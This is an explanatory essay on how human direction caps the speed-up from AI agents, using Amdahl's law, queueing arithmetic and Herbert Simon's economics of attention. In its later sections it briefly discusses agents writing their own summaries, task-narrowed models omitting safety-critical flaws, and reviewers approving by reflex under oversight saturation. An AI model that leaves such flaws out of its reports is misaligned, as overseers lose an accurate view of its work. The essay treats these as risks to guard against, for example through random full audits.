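# How far human direction limits the speed-up from AI

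## What is Amdahl's law, and when does AI work wait on people?

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering that gives the most a whole job can speed up when part of it stays as slow as before. If a fifth of a job takes as long as it always did, the whole job can finish at most five times as fast, however much the other four fifths speed up. Engineers first used the rule to judge computers with many processors, but it also applies to a job that a fast worker shares with a slow one. A good deal of programming, research and office work is now shared this way, with an AI system doing most of the labour while a person says what to do, checks the results and decides what happens next.

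### The argument of 1967

Gene Amdahl designed IBM's System/360 mainframes. At a computer conference in Atlantic City in April 1967, he defended the single fast processor as the way to build faster machines. Others wanted to connect many processors, and their main example was the ILLIAC IV, a machine planned with 256 of them. Amdahl (1967) made his case in a three-page paper, *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*.

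Amdahl's case starts from the observation that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went to what he called data management housekeeping, roughly the work of getting data into place and keeping track of it. That share had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping also appeared to be sequential, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before, so adding a second processor would not speed it up. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the overhead, but that reducing it to a third was highly improbable. From this he concluded that throughput could be at most five to seven times the sequential rate.

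If 40% of a job is overhead that cannot be sped up, the whole job can run at most 1/0.4, or two and a half, times as fast. Halving the overhead to 20% raises the limit to five times, and cutting it to a third of its original size, about 13%, raises the limit to seven and a half. Amdahl's "five to seven" was therefore generous to his opponents, because it assumed a reduction in overhead that ten years of production runs had not shown.

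Amdahl added that the same ceiling applies even if a separate processor does the housekeeping while the rest of the machine does the calculation. Suppose housekeeping is a fifth of the work. The housekeeping processor then needs a fifth of the original time, and the job cannot finish sooner than that. The rest of the machine has four times as much work to do in that time, so making it more than about four times as fast as the housekeeping processor does not shorten the job (Amdahl wrote three to four). He concluded that effort on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

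The printed paper contains no equation, as the editors of a 2007 reprint pointed out. HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl A Personal Tribute* (2015), a colleague's recollections, says that the formula was on Amdahl's slides at the talk. It credits the name "Amdahl's law" to Willis Ware, who printed the algebra in a RAND Corporation report three years later. The abstract of Amdahl (2013), a late autobiographical article, also mentions an original formula that he presented in Atlantic City. The tribute gives an overhead of 25 to 45% and a gain of two to four times, which differ from the paper's figures. The printed text is better evidence for what he claimed, though both sets of figures fit the same formula.

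Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law How AI Scaling Laws Shape Computer Architecture*, writes it in the usual modern form:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Speed-up is the old completion time divided by the new one. In Amdahl's law, p is the fraction of the old time that can go faster, and N is the number of processors that share that part of the work. If the old time is 1, the part that benefits shrinks from p to p/N, and the rest stays at 1 − p. The new time is therefore (1 − p) + p/N, and the speed-up is 1/((1 − p) + p/N). As N grows, p/N approaches zero and the speed-up approaches, but never reaches, 1/(1 − p).

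Moving house works the same way. Suppose someone has eight hours of packing to do and then a two-hour drive to the new flat, ten hours in all. With four people packing, the packing takes two hours and the whole move takes four, a speed-up of 2.5. With eight people, the move takes three hours. With eighty, the packing takes six minutes and the move takes two hours and six minutes, so the last seventy-two packers save only fifty-four minutes. However many people pack, the drive still takes two hours, so the speed-up can't exceed five.

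Amdahl expected that in real programs, housekeeping would take about 25% of the instructions and another 10% or so of operations would have to run in sequence. That leaves about 65% for parallel work, and the formula then gives a speed-up of roughly 2.7 with thirty-two arithmetic units.

Lu lists the formula's assumptions as identical processors, gains that come from adding more of them, and a fixed split between the serial and parallel parts. The algebra doesn't need the first two, because N can stand for how many times faster the p part goes, for any reason. HPCwire's tribute describes the formula this way, as the standard one for a process of fixed size that runs at two speeds. The fixed split is an assumption about the job itself, and a job may break it. The tribute also says that Amdahl never meant his argument to cover machines whose processors have their own memories and run their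 own instructions, and that he supported such machines in later years. The algebra still holds, but anyone who applies the law to a new kind of work has to estimate the slow part and assume it will stay fixed, and both the estimate and the assumption are open to challenge.

### Where the machine stops

In Amdahl's computers the slow part was housekeeping. In much AI work it is a person.

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that takes a goal and then chooses and carries out its own steps towards it. It searches, opens files, runs code and checks the results until it has something to deliver or gets stuck. People usually work with agents in a cycle. A person sets a goal, one or more agents work on it, and the person reviews the results and chooses the next step, which becomes the next goal. Direction is the person's part of this cycle.

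For example, an analyst in a city transport department might use an AI agent to review the literature on whether lower speed limits reduce injuries to children. The times below are invented, but the day they describe is ordinary.

| Time | What happens | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:30 | The analyst writes down the question and what counts as a study | has not started |
| 9:30–9:50 | The agent finds 400 titles and drafts a rule for discarding most of them | works |
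| 9:50–11:00 | The analyst is in a meeting | waits |
| 11:00–11:20 | She reads the rule and tightens it: only studies with comparison streets | waits |
| 11:20–12:00 | The agent tabulates the 60 papers that pass; some measure traffic speed instead of injuries, and it stops with a question about them | works |
| 12:00–14:00 | Lunch, then another project | waits |
| 14:00–14:10 | She decides to keep those papers, in a separate table | waits |
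| 14:10–14:40 | The agent rebuilds the tables and drafts the review | works |
| 14:40–16:00 | She is on the phone to a contractor | waits |
| 16:00–16:45 | She reads the draft and accepts it | waits |

The review took seven hours and forty-five minutes. The agent worked on it for 90 minutes and the analyst for 105 minutes. Nobody worked on it for the remaining four and a half hours.

If her agent were ten times as fast but her diary stayed the same, she would still come back to the review at eleven, two and four, and it would still end at 16:45. The agent would just wait longer. If she cleared her diary and answered each question the moment it arrived, the review would take three and a quarter hours with the original agent and a little under two with the fast one. For some of the time the agent is waiting, she is thinking about the review, but for much more of it she is somewhere else. A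 better calendar can cut the time she is elsewhere, but not the hundred and five minutes she spends giving direction, which, like the two-hour drive, stay the same however fast the agent is.

More agents could have filled the gaps only if the next piece of work didn't need the analyst's answer. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many of the blanks can be filled independently, so ten solvers could share them out. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so they have to be worked out in sequence. A stack of easy puzzles may need as much computation in total as one hard puzzle, but extra processors help only with the easy stack. Searching 400 titles is like the easy stack, since a hundred agents could split it. Tabulating the right 60 papers had to wait until 11:20, when the analyst settled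 the rule for choosing them.

The steps here depend on each other a little less strictly than in Sudoku. The agent could have guessed which rule she would choose and started on the papers at 9:50. That would have saved the morning's wait if the guess was right, and wasted only forty minutes of machine time if it was wrong. Liu and colleagues similarly note that a problem that is serial in general may still have easy instances, or an approximate solution good enough for practical use. How much human direction delays the work therefore depends partly on how predictable the person's answers are.

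### Completion time and throughput

Completion time is how long one project takes from start to finish, including waiting. Throughput is the amount of work finished per hour. Amdahl stated his limit in terms of throughput, but the choice of measure hardly matters for a computer that runs one job at a time, because halving the time for each job doubles the number of jobs finished in a day.

When projects overlap, throughput can rise without any single project finishing sooner. Suppose the analyst had no meeting, no contractor and no other duties, and spent the gaps directing three more reviews of the same kind. Four reviews need 420 minutes of her attention, and the day from 9:00 to 16:45 has 465, which leaves 45 minutes for lunch. If the questions arrived when she was free to answer them, she would finish four reviews in the time one used to take, though none would be ready any earlier.

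Whether throughput or completion time matters depends on who is waiting. A software firm with five hundred small bugs to fix wants high throughput, and does not much mind how long any one bug takes. A researcher whose next experiment depends on the result of the last one wants a short completion time. Amdahl's law defines speed-up in terms of completion time, so a team can quadruple its throughput without any speed-up in this sense. The claim "AI has made the team four times faster" could refer to either measure.

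### Machines that get their ends from people

All this matters most for designs that deliberately keep a role for people. The fullest plan of that kind is in Drexler (2019), *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published just before large language models came into wide use. Drexler describes AI as a set of services. Each service is a system that performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program, and it typically delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. Language translation is the standard example. General intelligence is then a large pool of services, including the service of developing new ones when people want them. Today's AI agents fit this plan, since Drexler counts a stable agent that sticks to its task as another product that provides a service. He contrasts the plan with an older expectation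 of a single self-improving machine with its own goals. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that the model fits "today's reality quite well", even though language models were unlike anything he had anticipated.

In such a world people set the goals, which takes time. Drexler's list of tasks for advanced AI includes interpreting requests, asking for clarification and assessing feedback from users, and at each of these points the work may have to wait for a person's input. If the waits are long, they slow the work, and someone willing to let the machines choose their own next goals would avoid that delay.

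Drexler thought that keeping people involved would cause little delay, at least in basic research on AI technology. He separated three things that people do in research and development. Participation means acting inside the process, which can delay it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching for trouble so that someone can step in. He argued that guidance and monitoring can both happen outside the main research loop, so neither has to delay it. He expected extensive human involvement for products that act on the world, and regarded it as part of finding out what people want. He would also leave high-level strategy to people, because he thought quality matters more there than speed.

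The transport analyst does not fit neatly into this scheme. Her work is guidance, because she sets objectives and assesses results, but the agent cannot continue until she has done it, which is how Drexler describes participation. If the agent had kept working during her meeting and adjusted course when she answered, the same decisions would have delayed the project much less. The speed of a design like Drexler's therefore depends less on who chooses the goals than on how often work has to stop while they choose.

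## How does human direction cap the speed of AI work?

Amdahl's formula uses two quantities to calculate how much time a project loses while people decide. The human share, h, is the fraction of the project's time that direction took before machines sped up the rest. Machine speed, s, is how many times faster the rest now goes.

### The limit on one project

Suppose a developer adds online booking to a clinic's website. Working alone, she needs 40 hours. She spends 4 of them deciding what the booking page should do, checking what she has built and choosing what to do next, and the other 36 writing and testing code. Direction takes 4 hours in 40, so h is 0.1. Now she hands the coding and testing to an AI agent and keeps the direction for herself.

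With h in place of 1 − p and s in place of N, Amdahl's formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Human direction still takes a share h of the original time, while the rest shrinks from 1 − h to (1 − h)/s. The speed-up therefore cannot exceed 1/h, however fast the agent becomes. For the booking page, that limit is 10.

| Speed of the agent | Direction | Coding | Whole project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
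| Same as the developer | 4 h | 36 h | 40 h | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 4 h | 3 h 36 min | 7 h 36 min | 5.3 |
| 100 times faster | 4 h | 22 min | 4 h 22 min | 9.2 |
| Infinitely fast | 4 h | 0 | 4 h | 10 |

Once the agent is 100 times faster, further increases in its speed add little. Doubling its speed again saves 11 minutes and raises the overall speed-up by about 4%. Halving the time spent on human direction to two hours raises the overall speed-up by about 85%, to nearly 17 times.

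With a slow agent, by contrast, a faster machine helps more. The two improvements help equally when the agent's part takes as long as hers, which for the booking page happens at nine times the old speed. In general, this happens at s = (1 − h)/h, where the project reaches half of its maximum speed-up.

The limit of 1/h is a best case, because it assumes that everything except direction gets faster. In *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, the blogger evnm gives the example of a dish that needs 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes in the oven. Buying the vegetables ready-cut reduces the chopping to a minute, but the meal arrives only 23% sooner. Software work has similar waits, such as automated tests that run for half an hour and releases that have to go out gradually to be safe. If 4 of the 36 hours on the booking page were spent on such waits, the limit would fall from 10 to 5.

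### The limit on one person's output

A firm with a long list of projects may care more about throughput, which has a limit of its own.

Let d, the direction time, be the hours of attention that one decision takes, including the time to get back into the context. A person can then make at most 1/d decisions per hour. Let w, the work per decision, be the useful machine work that one decision starts, measured in the hours a skilled person would need to do it. A person can therefore start at most w/d hours of useful work per hour of attention.

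Suppose the developer's 4 hours of direction consist of sixteen 15-minute decisions. Together they govern 36 hours of coding, so each decision starts 2.25 hours of work, and w/d is 2.25 / 0.25 = 9. Each hour of direction thus covers 9 hours of coding, and adding the hour of direction itself gives 10, which equals 1/h. The two limits always match in this way when one person makes all the decisions, because 1/h = 1 + w/d.

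The developer needs an extremely fast agent to get near a speed-up of 10 on a single project, but she can raise her throughput nearly as much with a modestly fast one. With an agent 10 times as fast as she is, she finishes about five projects a week if she takes them one at a time, and she spends nearly half the week waiting for the agent. If she directs a second project while the first is running, she can approach ten a week. Ten projects contain 360 hours of coding, which the agent does in 36, so even one agent could almost keep up.

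When a developer spends the whole day directing AI, their output is limited to w/d, the useful work per decision divided by the attention each decision takes. This limit doesn't depend on machine speed, so output can rise only if each decision takes less attention, each decision produces more useful work, or more people make decisions.

Giving idle agents more work can reduce output. A firm with forty-eight of its fifty rented agents idle could have each agent write five versions of every change. Since w includes only useful work, it rises only if the extra versions lead to a better booking page. Meanwhile, the developer has five versions to read. If that lengthens a decision from 15 minutes to 25 and w stays the same, w/d falls from 9 to 5.4.

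*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) draws the same distinction for software, between the rate at which candidate changes appear and the rate at which trustworthy changes reach users. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives a capacity condition for chip design: the number of candidates per hour, multiplied by the share that goes to checking and by the hours each check takes, must stay below the number of checkers. One engineer who needs 15 minutes per check can handle fewer than four candidates an hour on average, so if a generator produces forty, a filter must discard most of them before they reach her. Wang warns that without such a filter the number of accepted changes may fall.

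Adding people works best when they direct separate projects, because people on a shared project also have to agree with one another. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a team in which each member adds coordination overhead, which grows with the agents' output. For a large project, the fastest team in the model has 100 people without AI and 18 with agents that multiply each person's output by ten. The project then takes a little over half as long, even though the task itself requires nine-tenths less human work. Liang chose the overhead figures for illustration, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The result also depends on the assumption that more machine output means more to reconcile.

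### Attention and response delay

So far the developer has answered every question the moment it arrived. *Amdahl's law for AI agents* (Mathews, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, also puts the maximum speed-up at one divided by the human fraction, but its human fraction includes all the time the system waits for a person. This combines the minutes the developer spends thinking about a question with the hours she spends elsewhere, although the two behave differently.

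Suppose she directs several booking pages at once, with agents 100 times as fast as she is, and decisions fill 80% of her week. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, questions arrive at random and some decisions take much longer than others. The average wait is then the average length of a decision, 15 minutes, multiplied by the ratio of her busy time to her free time. That ratio is 80 to 20, or four, so a question waits an hour on average before she gets to it. Her decision takes another 15 minutes, so the average response delay is an hour and a quarter. Sixteen such delays take 20 hours, and the coding adds 22 minutes.

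She now finishes eight projects a week instead of one, but she completes each only about twice as fast as before. If she fills 90% of her week, she finishes only one more project, and each takes 40 hours, as long as when she did everything by hand. Mathews takes the same multiples from the engineer Donald Reinertsen's work on product development, where a queue is four times as long at 80% of capacity as at 50%, and nine times as long at 90%.

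A firm can cut the response delay without reducing the attention its developer spends. It can put a second person on call, set fixed times for questions, or have the agent ask before it needs the answer. A developer with fewer projects also answers sooner. To reduce the attention she spends, the firm has to make decisions quicker or less frequent, with clearer reports, tests that settle questions without her, or written rules that prevent repeat questions. These measures also reduce the delay because they shorten the queue of questions.

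### The argument in writing about AI

Several people have applied Amdahl's law to AI work, most starting from programming. Schmidt (2024), in *Amdahl's Law and AI Productivity*, argued that decision-making and task planning limit what a firm gains from faster coding, and advised technology chiefs to set clearer priorities. By early 2026 Mathews had put the limit in a table based on the share of work that humans do. If that share is 50%, the work can go at most 2 times faster, and if it is 5%, at most 20 times faster.

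Jones (2026) makes a related argument about whole economies in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He calls slow steps like these weak links, and expects large gains in growth only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

Liang applies the limit to science. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is a chain of insights that must happen in sequence, the speed-up is limited to ten times, which Liang takes to match the forecast. But a tenfold speed-up would compress a century into ten years at best, which matches only the slow end of Amodei's range. Five years would require a sequential share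 of 5%. The 10% figure is also an assumption that no measurement supports.

The best-known statement of this limit from an AI company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It forecasts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Anthropic's model Claude writes it. Later, the essay cites Amdahl's law to warn that if machines do most of AI development while people still set research directions and judge results, the parts that have not sped up will cap the overall pace. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become "a new bottleneck" as more code moves through the company. It also reports more new ideas and tools than its staff have the capacity to pursue, which means they lack time to choose among ideas as well as to check code. These are firsthand reports, but the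 essay gives no figure for how long code changes wait for review.

In the same scenario, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, which is 100 to 1,000 times as much per person. Under the 1/h limit, direction could take at most 1% of the work for a 100-fold gain and 0.1% for a 1,000-fold gain. Someone who needs 15 minutes per decision would have to start about 25 hours of useful work with each one for the 100-fold gain, and about 250 hours for the 1,000-fold gain. Elsewhere Anthropic supposes that direction-setting is a "single-digit fraction" of the work. A fraction of 9% would limit the gain to about 11-fold, and the limit reaches 100-fold only if the fraction is 1%.

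### What the limits assume

Both limits assume that people cannot delegate direction. If the developer lets the agent make half of her decisions, she spends two hours on the project, the limit on its speed-up doubles to 20, and the work per decision roughly doubles too. If she lets the agent make all of them, both limits disappear. Delegating to a colleague instead raises the number of projects the two can finish, but building the booking page takes no less time if every decision depends on the one before.

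The formula for the speed-up also assumes that direction cannot overlap with the work it governs. If the agent instead guesses her answers, always correctly, and carries on without waiting, the two can overlap. At 10 times her speed, the agent needs 3 hours and 36 minutes for the coding, which fits within her 4 hours of direction. The project then takes 4 hours, a speed-up of 10 rather than the 5.3 given by the formula. Overlap therefore lets the project reach the limit at a lower agent speed but not pass it, just as moving housekeeping to a separate processor did not raise Amdahl's limit. The project can pass the limit only if it finishes before she has finished deciding, for instance if the page goes live and she reviews it the following week. Even then w/d still holds, because she spends the same 15 minutes on each decision and reviews pile up if pages arrive faster than she can review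 them. Wang adds that a faster generator may save no time at all when its output was already waiting for a scheduled review.

Both limits also depend on direction itself not speeding up. If better tools let her make each decision in half the time, the limits roughly double. Tools already save some of this time. At Mathews's company, an agent carried a change through 67 files in under half an hour, and he spent a few minutes on the result because automated tests had checked the files. Anthropic has Claude read proposed changes before they merge. Mathews expects clarification and checking to shrink in this way, and matters of taste and new decisions to shrink least. Next year's limit therefore depends on how much of today's direction is clarification and checking, and on whether the human share stays the same as projects grow.

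The easiest premise to miss is that ten times the output needs ten times the direction. Often, a person can replace some of the thinking with extra machine work. The developer could spend an hour working out which of twelve page layouts patients will prefer, or she could have the agent build all twelve and see which brings in the most bookings. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore treat human labour as a possible bottleneck in AI research, whose severity depends on how far the inputs can replace one another.

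Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for this. In his model of AI research, people keep a share h of the tasks and machine labour for the rest is unlimited. The most research that the same staff can then produce, as a multiple of what they produced without machines, is

maximum gain = h^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The formula reduces to 1/h only when σ is 0, meaning that no substitution is possible. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61 in his calibration, which raises the maximum for a human share of 10% from 10 times to about 370. That value describes research tasks in general. It may be much harder to substitute extra labour for deciding what is worth doing than to substitute one kind of experiment for another, in which case the true limit would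 be closer to 10.

Some evidence suggests that proportions do shift. In a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before 2025. He assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If code and the researcher's other work had to stay in strict proportion, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, so an eightfold increase would be impossible. He infers that σ is at least 0.5, and adds that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

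AI-written code may be wordier, but after adjusting for that with Kwa's rough central estimate, there is still more than four times as much code as before. His other caveat, that some of the new code may be barely useful, is harder to deal with. If machines that would otherwise be idle are producing code that adds little, as the fifty agents did with their five versions, the volume of code can grow eightfold while useful output stays under a strict limit. Kwa also splits the work into coding and everything else, but machines could take over much of everything else, such as running experiments and writing up results, without making any of the decisions.

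## What does Herbert Simon's economics of attention say about directing machines?

Attention limits how much one person can produce with machines, and much of it goes into reading what the machines produce. Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics, studied the same problem in organisations long before there were AI agents. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon (1971) asked how firms and government agencies should operate when they have plenty of information and too little time to take it in.

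### Rabbits and line printers

Simon argued that plenty of one thing means a shortage of whatever it consumes. His example was a pair of rabbits, male and female, that his neighbours had bought for their daughter. Whether the neighbourhood now had too many rabbits depended on how much lettuce there was. Information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and people have to ration their attention among all the things that might use it up.

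Most of the time spent on information is therefore spent by its recipients. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reprints Simon's advice to friends that they work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel. A newspaper takes a lot of reading time in total because it has so many readers. An agent's report may have only one reader, but the agent writes it in seconds, so nearly all the time spent on it is also the reader's.

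Organisations tend to overlook how much attention it takes to read what machines produce. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes Simon's story of a Foreign Office whose teletypes fell behind with incoming dispatches in busy periods. The office replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently no one asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could cope with more. A firm makes the same mistake if it rents faster AI agents when finished work is already waiting to be read. Simon blamed habits left over from a time when information was scarce.

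Simon's remedy was a test for any new information system, whether a computer or a new department. The system reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information "previously received by others" than it produces. He called such a system a condenser, and wanted its designers to ask first how much information it would keep away from people. *Information and Attention*, a short essay for managers, quotes the two ways he thought it could do this. It can store material that people would otherwise have to take in, or turn it into something quicker to read.

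Much of what AI agents offer does not condense information "previously received by others". Suppose the developer building the clinic's booking page has an agent watch forty other clinics' websites and send her one page about them each week. The agent condenses a lot of information, but she never read those websites before, so the weekly page takes up more of her time, though it may be worth reading. A summary of test results that she used to read in full does save attention, unless she distrusts it and reads the results as well.

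### Stopping at good enough

Simon's interest in attention came from his theory of decisions. He held that rationality is bounded, so people "satisfice", or do as well as they think possible, rather than comparing all their options and choosing the best, as economists had assumed. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* explains that people satisfice because finding out about the options takes effort and they often can't know the consequences. In *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien trace the limits on rationality largely to limited attention, and date Simon's interest in how organisations direct their managers' attention to 1947.

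Suppose the developer needs a payment service and there are thirty on the market. She wants one that takes the clinic's usual cards and charges less than 2%. The fourth one she looks at does both, and she stops. She would have to examine the other twenty-six to be sure it was the best, and the improvement would probably not be worth the time. An agent could examine all thirty for her for almost nothing, but she would still have to decide what counts as good enough.

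People who review agents' work stop early in much the same way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers checking software agents' finished work used the agent's plan to understand what it had done and test results to judge whether the code was correct. They skimmed most of the rest. The study calls these habits necessary adaptations, and criticises oversight research for aiming at continuous control, which doesn't scale. It seems right that reading everything doesn't scale. But passing tests are weak evidence about cases they don't cover, so how well developers can supervise by test results depends on how good the tests are.

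### What an hour of attention costs

Using an hour for one task means giving up the best other use of that hour, even when no one pays for it. For a developer who directs agents all day and has more projects than she can take on, the best other use is the most valuable machine work she could have started in that time. In the booking example, each hour of direction starts nine hours of coding. Using an hour of her attention therefore means giving up about nine hours of skilled work, provided the next project on her list is as useful as the current one and machine time is cheap. If she has nothing else to direct, she gives up only whatever else she would do while she waits.

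An agent can work out when to interrupt her if it knows how much other work her time makes possible. If she spends 15 minutes answering a question, two and a quarter hours of work elsewhere don't get done. If the agent could find the answer in the clinic's old emails, it should look there first. If the answer isn't written down anywhere, the agent has to guess or ask. Suppose a wrong guess would do harm that she would give up 20 hours of that work to avoid. Then the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than about an 11% chance of being wrong.

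*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) extends this reasoning to several agents that share one person. Each agent can search for missing information, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or ask. When the person has little time, prices on attention lead the agents to search more and ask less. But the number of questions is a poor guide to how well agents use someone's attention. If an agent can withdraw a question that it has since resolved, it should ask more often, and the total cost falls. The question holds a place in the queue while the agent keeps searching, and if the search succeeds, the person never has to read it.

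The study also finds that adding a task can reverse the order in which a person should answer two others. Suppose each answer takes her 15 minutes. One agent is idle until she replies, and another needs a reply within half an hour to make the day's software release. She should answer the idle agent first, because she can still answer the other in time. But if the live website breaks and takes up her first 15 minutes, she should answer the release agent next, because it would miss the release if she answered the idle agent before it. An agent that sees only its own project can't work out this order, so *When Should AI Agents Ask?* recommends coordinating the questions centrally.

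### When a summary is worth using

She can use the same rate, nine hours of work per hour of attention, to decide whether to read a report in full or rely on a summary. If the agent's full report on a finished stage takes her 30 minutes to read and a summary takes 10, the summary saves 20 minutes of her attention, which is worth three hours of work.

She has to weigh this saving against the errors she would have caught in the full report. Suppose one report in five contains a serious error, and she catches 90% of these errors when she reads in full but 50% from the summary. Using the summary then makes her miss an extra error in 8% of reports. Each missed error later takes an hour of her attention to correct, which means nine hours of lost work, and does harm to the clinic that she considers as bad as losing another 21. With an 8% chance of losing 30 hours, she loses 2.4 hours per report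 on average. The summary saves three hours, so it is narrowly worth using.

If errors were more common the answer would change. The summary stops paying when it adds more than a 10% chance of a missed error, since 10% of 30 hours is three. That threshold depends on the price of her attention:

| Work that an hour of attention could start | Value of 20 minutes saved | Cost of a missed error | Highest acceptable extra chance of missing one |
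|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 4% |
| 9 hours | 3 hours | 30 hours | 10% |
| 18 hours | 6 hours | 39 hours | 15% |
| 90 hours | 30 hours | 111 hours | 27% |

So as agents do more with each decision, even a careful developer who makes this trade-off will read less and let more errors through. But the table holds the harm to the clinic constant at 21 hours, and a mistake may do more damage when each decision starts more work. If the harm doubled whenever the value of her attention doubled, the threshold would stay at 10%. She should therefore rely more on summaries only where the damage from an error grows more slowly than the amount of work each decision starts.

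### When the agent writes its own summary

The calculation took the 50% as known, but the developer can learn it only by comparing summaries with full reports, and the agent whose work she is reviewing has often written both. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) objects that developers build agents to present their own processing on their own terms, and that a human in the loop helps only if the person can inspect that processing independently. Simon's essay gives little help here, since his condenser summarised material from elsewhere, while the agent is summarising its own work.

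This can go wrong even if the agent isn't deceptive. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that, when given a narrow task, omit safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. It argues that a narrow prompt commits the model early and rules out the wider scan that an open prompt would invite, and that these models don't share the human bottleneck of limited attention. If so, an agent that she asks only whether bookings go through may not mention a flaw that exposes patients' records, even though it would have reported it if asked what was wrong with the page.

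One safeguard is to have a second system summarise the same work. Deutsch argued in the 1971 discussion that organisations need some redundancy, so that a single bottleneck doesn't eliminate important information. But redundancy also takes attention. If the second summary independently catches half of the serious errors, the two together catch 75%. In the example, that avoids an average loss of one and a half hours of work per report. Reading the second summary takes another ten minutes, which also uses up one and a half hours of work, so she gains nothing. If both systems miss the same errors, she is worse off. She does better if the second system reports only where it disagrees with the first.

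She can also read an occasional full report, chosen at random so that the agent can't predict which one. If she reads one in ten in addition to its summary, it takes an average of three minutes a report, and she finds out how much the summaries leave out. *Information and Attention* similarly advises managers to let the people closest to a problem solve it, but to go regularly and see how they do it.

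Asking the agent for more detail is a weaker safeguard. Shubik pointed out in the same discussion that full financial accounts don't protect the average stockholder, and that it is easy to swindle people with details and footnotes they don't understand. Simon's defence against being outtalked was his father's rule never to sign in the presence of a salesman, which gives a person time to find the hole in the argument. The rule works less well when more reports arrive in the meantime. A person with too many reports may start to approve them by reflex, a danger that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls oversight saturation.

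### Which agents, and which goals?

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the scarcity view to fleets of agents. In its account, people move from issuing commands to supervising, and their main problem becomes deciding which agents to scrutinize. An economic model of attention inside firms, by Wouter Dessein and co-authors, suggests focusing on a few agents rather than giving each an equal share. According to the abstract, quoted in the Organizations and Markets blog post *Rational Inattention* (2013), attention is worth more when it goes to someone who takes initiative, and initiative is worth more when others attend to it. The best arrangement therefore divides all the attention evenly among a few "leaders", and the firm does a few things very well and everything else less well.

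The model describes people who must coordinate with one another, so it may not apply to agents on separate projects. Where it does, giving fifty agents ten minutes of human attention each per day would achieve less than giving five of them 100 minutes each and leaving the other forty-five to do routine work. An extra minute of attention would then be worth more to some agents than to others, and an agent's first ten minutes might be worth very little.

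A filter also needs a rule about what to let through, and something has to supply that rule. Simon's manager already knew broadly what he was trying to do, and the system saved him time in doing it, but direction includes working out what to try to do. Suppose patients test the booking page and every booking succeeds, but several also look for a way to cancel an appointment. A filter that reports only failed bookings would leave this out, so the developer wouldn't learn that easy cancellation might prevent more empty slots at the clinic than the booking page itself.

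Deutsch's account of attention allows for such a discovery. He described a series of operations in which a person first recognises, loosely, what might deserve notice, such as something unfamiliar or out of place, then tracks it, interprets it, chooses a response, carries it out and learns from the result. A summary written to a fixed rule mostly helps with the middle steps. The first step depends on seeing things no one thought to ask about, and on remembering enough earlier cases to know that they are odd. Caulfield agrees with Deutsch on this, and thinks Simon wanted information systems to be too lean.

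Valuing an hour of her attention by the best machine work it could start has the same problem, because it assumes she already knows which work is best. An hour spent reading what the patients did starts no machine work, so by that measure it loses nine hours of work and gains nothing. But if the hour persuades her to build cancellation next, the 36 hours of coding that follow go into something the clinic needs. An agent could shorten the reading by going through all the test sessions and listing whatever looked odd, but she would still have to decide whether anything on the list changed what she wanted to build.

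## Does the human share stay fixed as the work grows?

The booking page example has so far assumed that the job stays the same size, as Amdahl's law does. But a developer with a much faster agent may take on a larger job, such as a booking system for every clinic in the region. If the larger system needs a hundred times the coding but still only four hours of direction, the human share shrinks and the limit on the speed-up rises. The limit stays the same if the direction also grows a hundredfold.

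### A job that grows with the machine

Computer engineers argued about the same question in the 1980s. In 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could make a practical program run more than 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on one processor. In *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, Denning (1988) pointed out that a limit of 200 amounts to assuming that at least half a percent of any practical program is sequential.

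Gustafson, Montry and Benner, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, beat the target with a machine of 1,024 processors (*Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, 1988). Their programs simulated sound waves, an unstable flow of gas and a beam under load. When they kept the size of each problem fixed, the whole machine was 502 to 637 times as fast as one processor. When they enlarged the problem in proportion to the number of processors, it was 1,009 to 1,020 times as fast.

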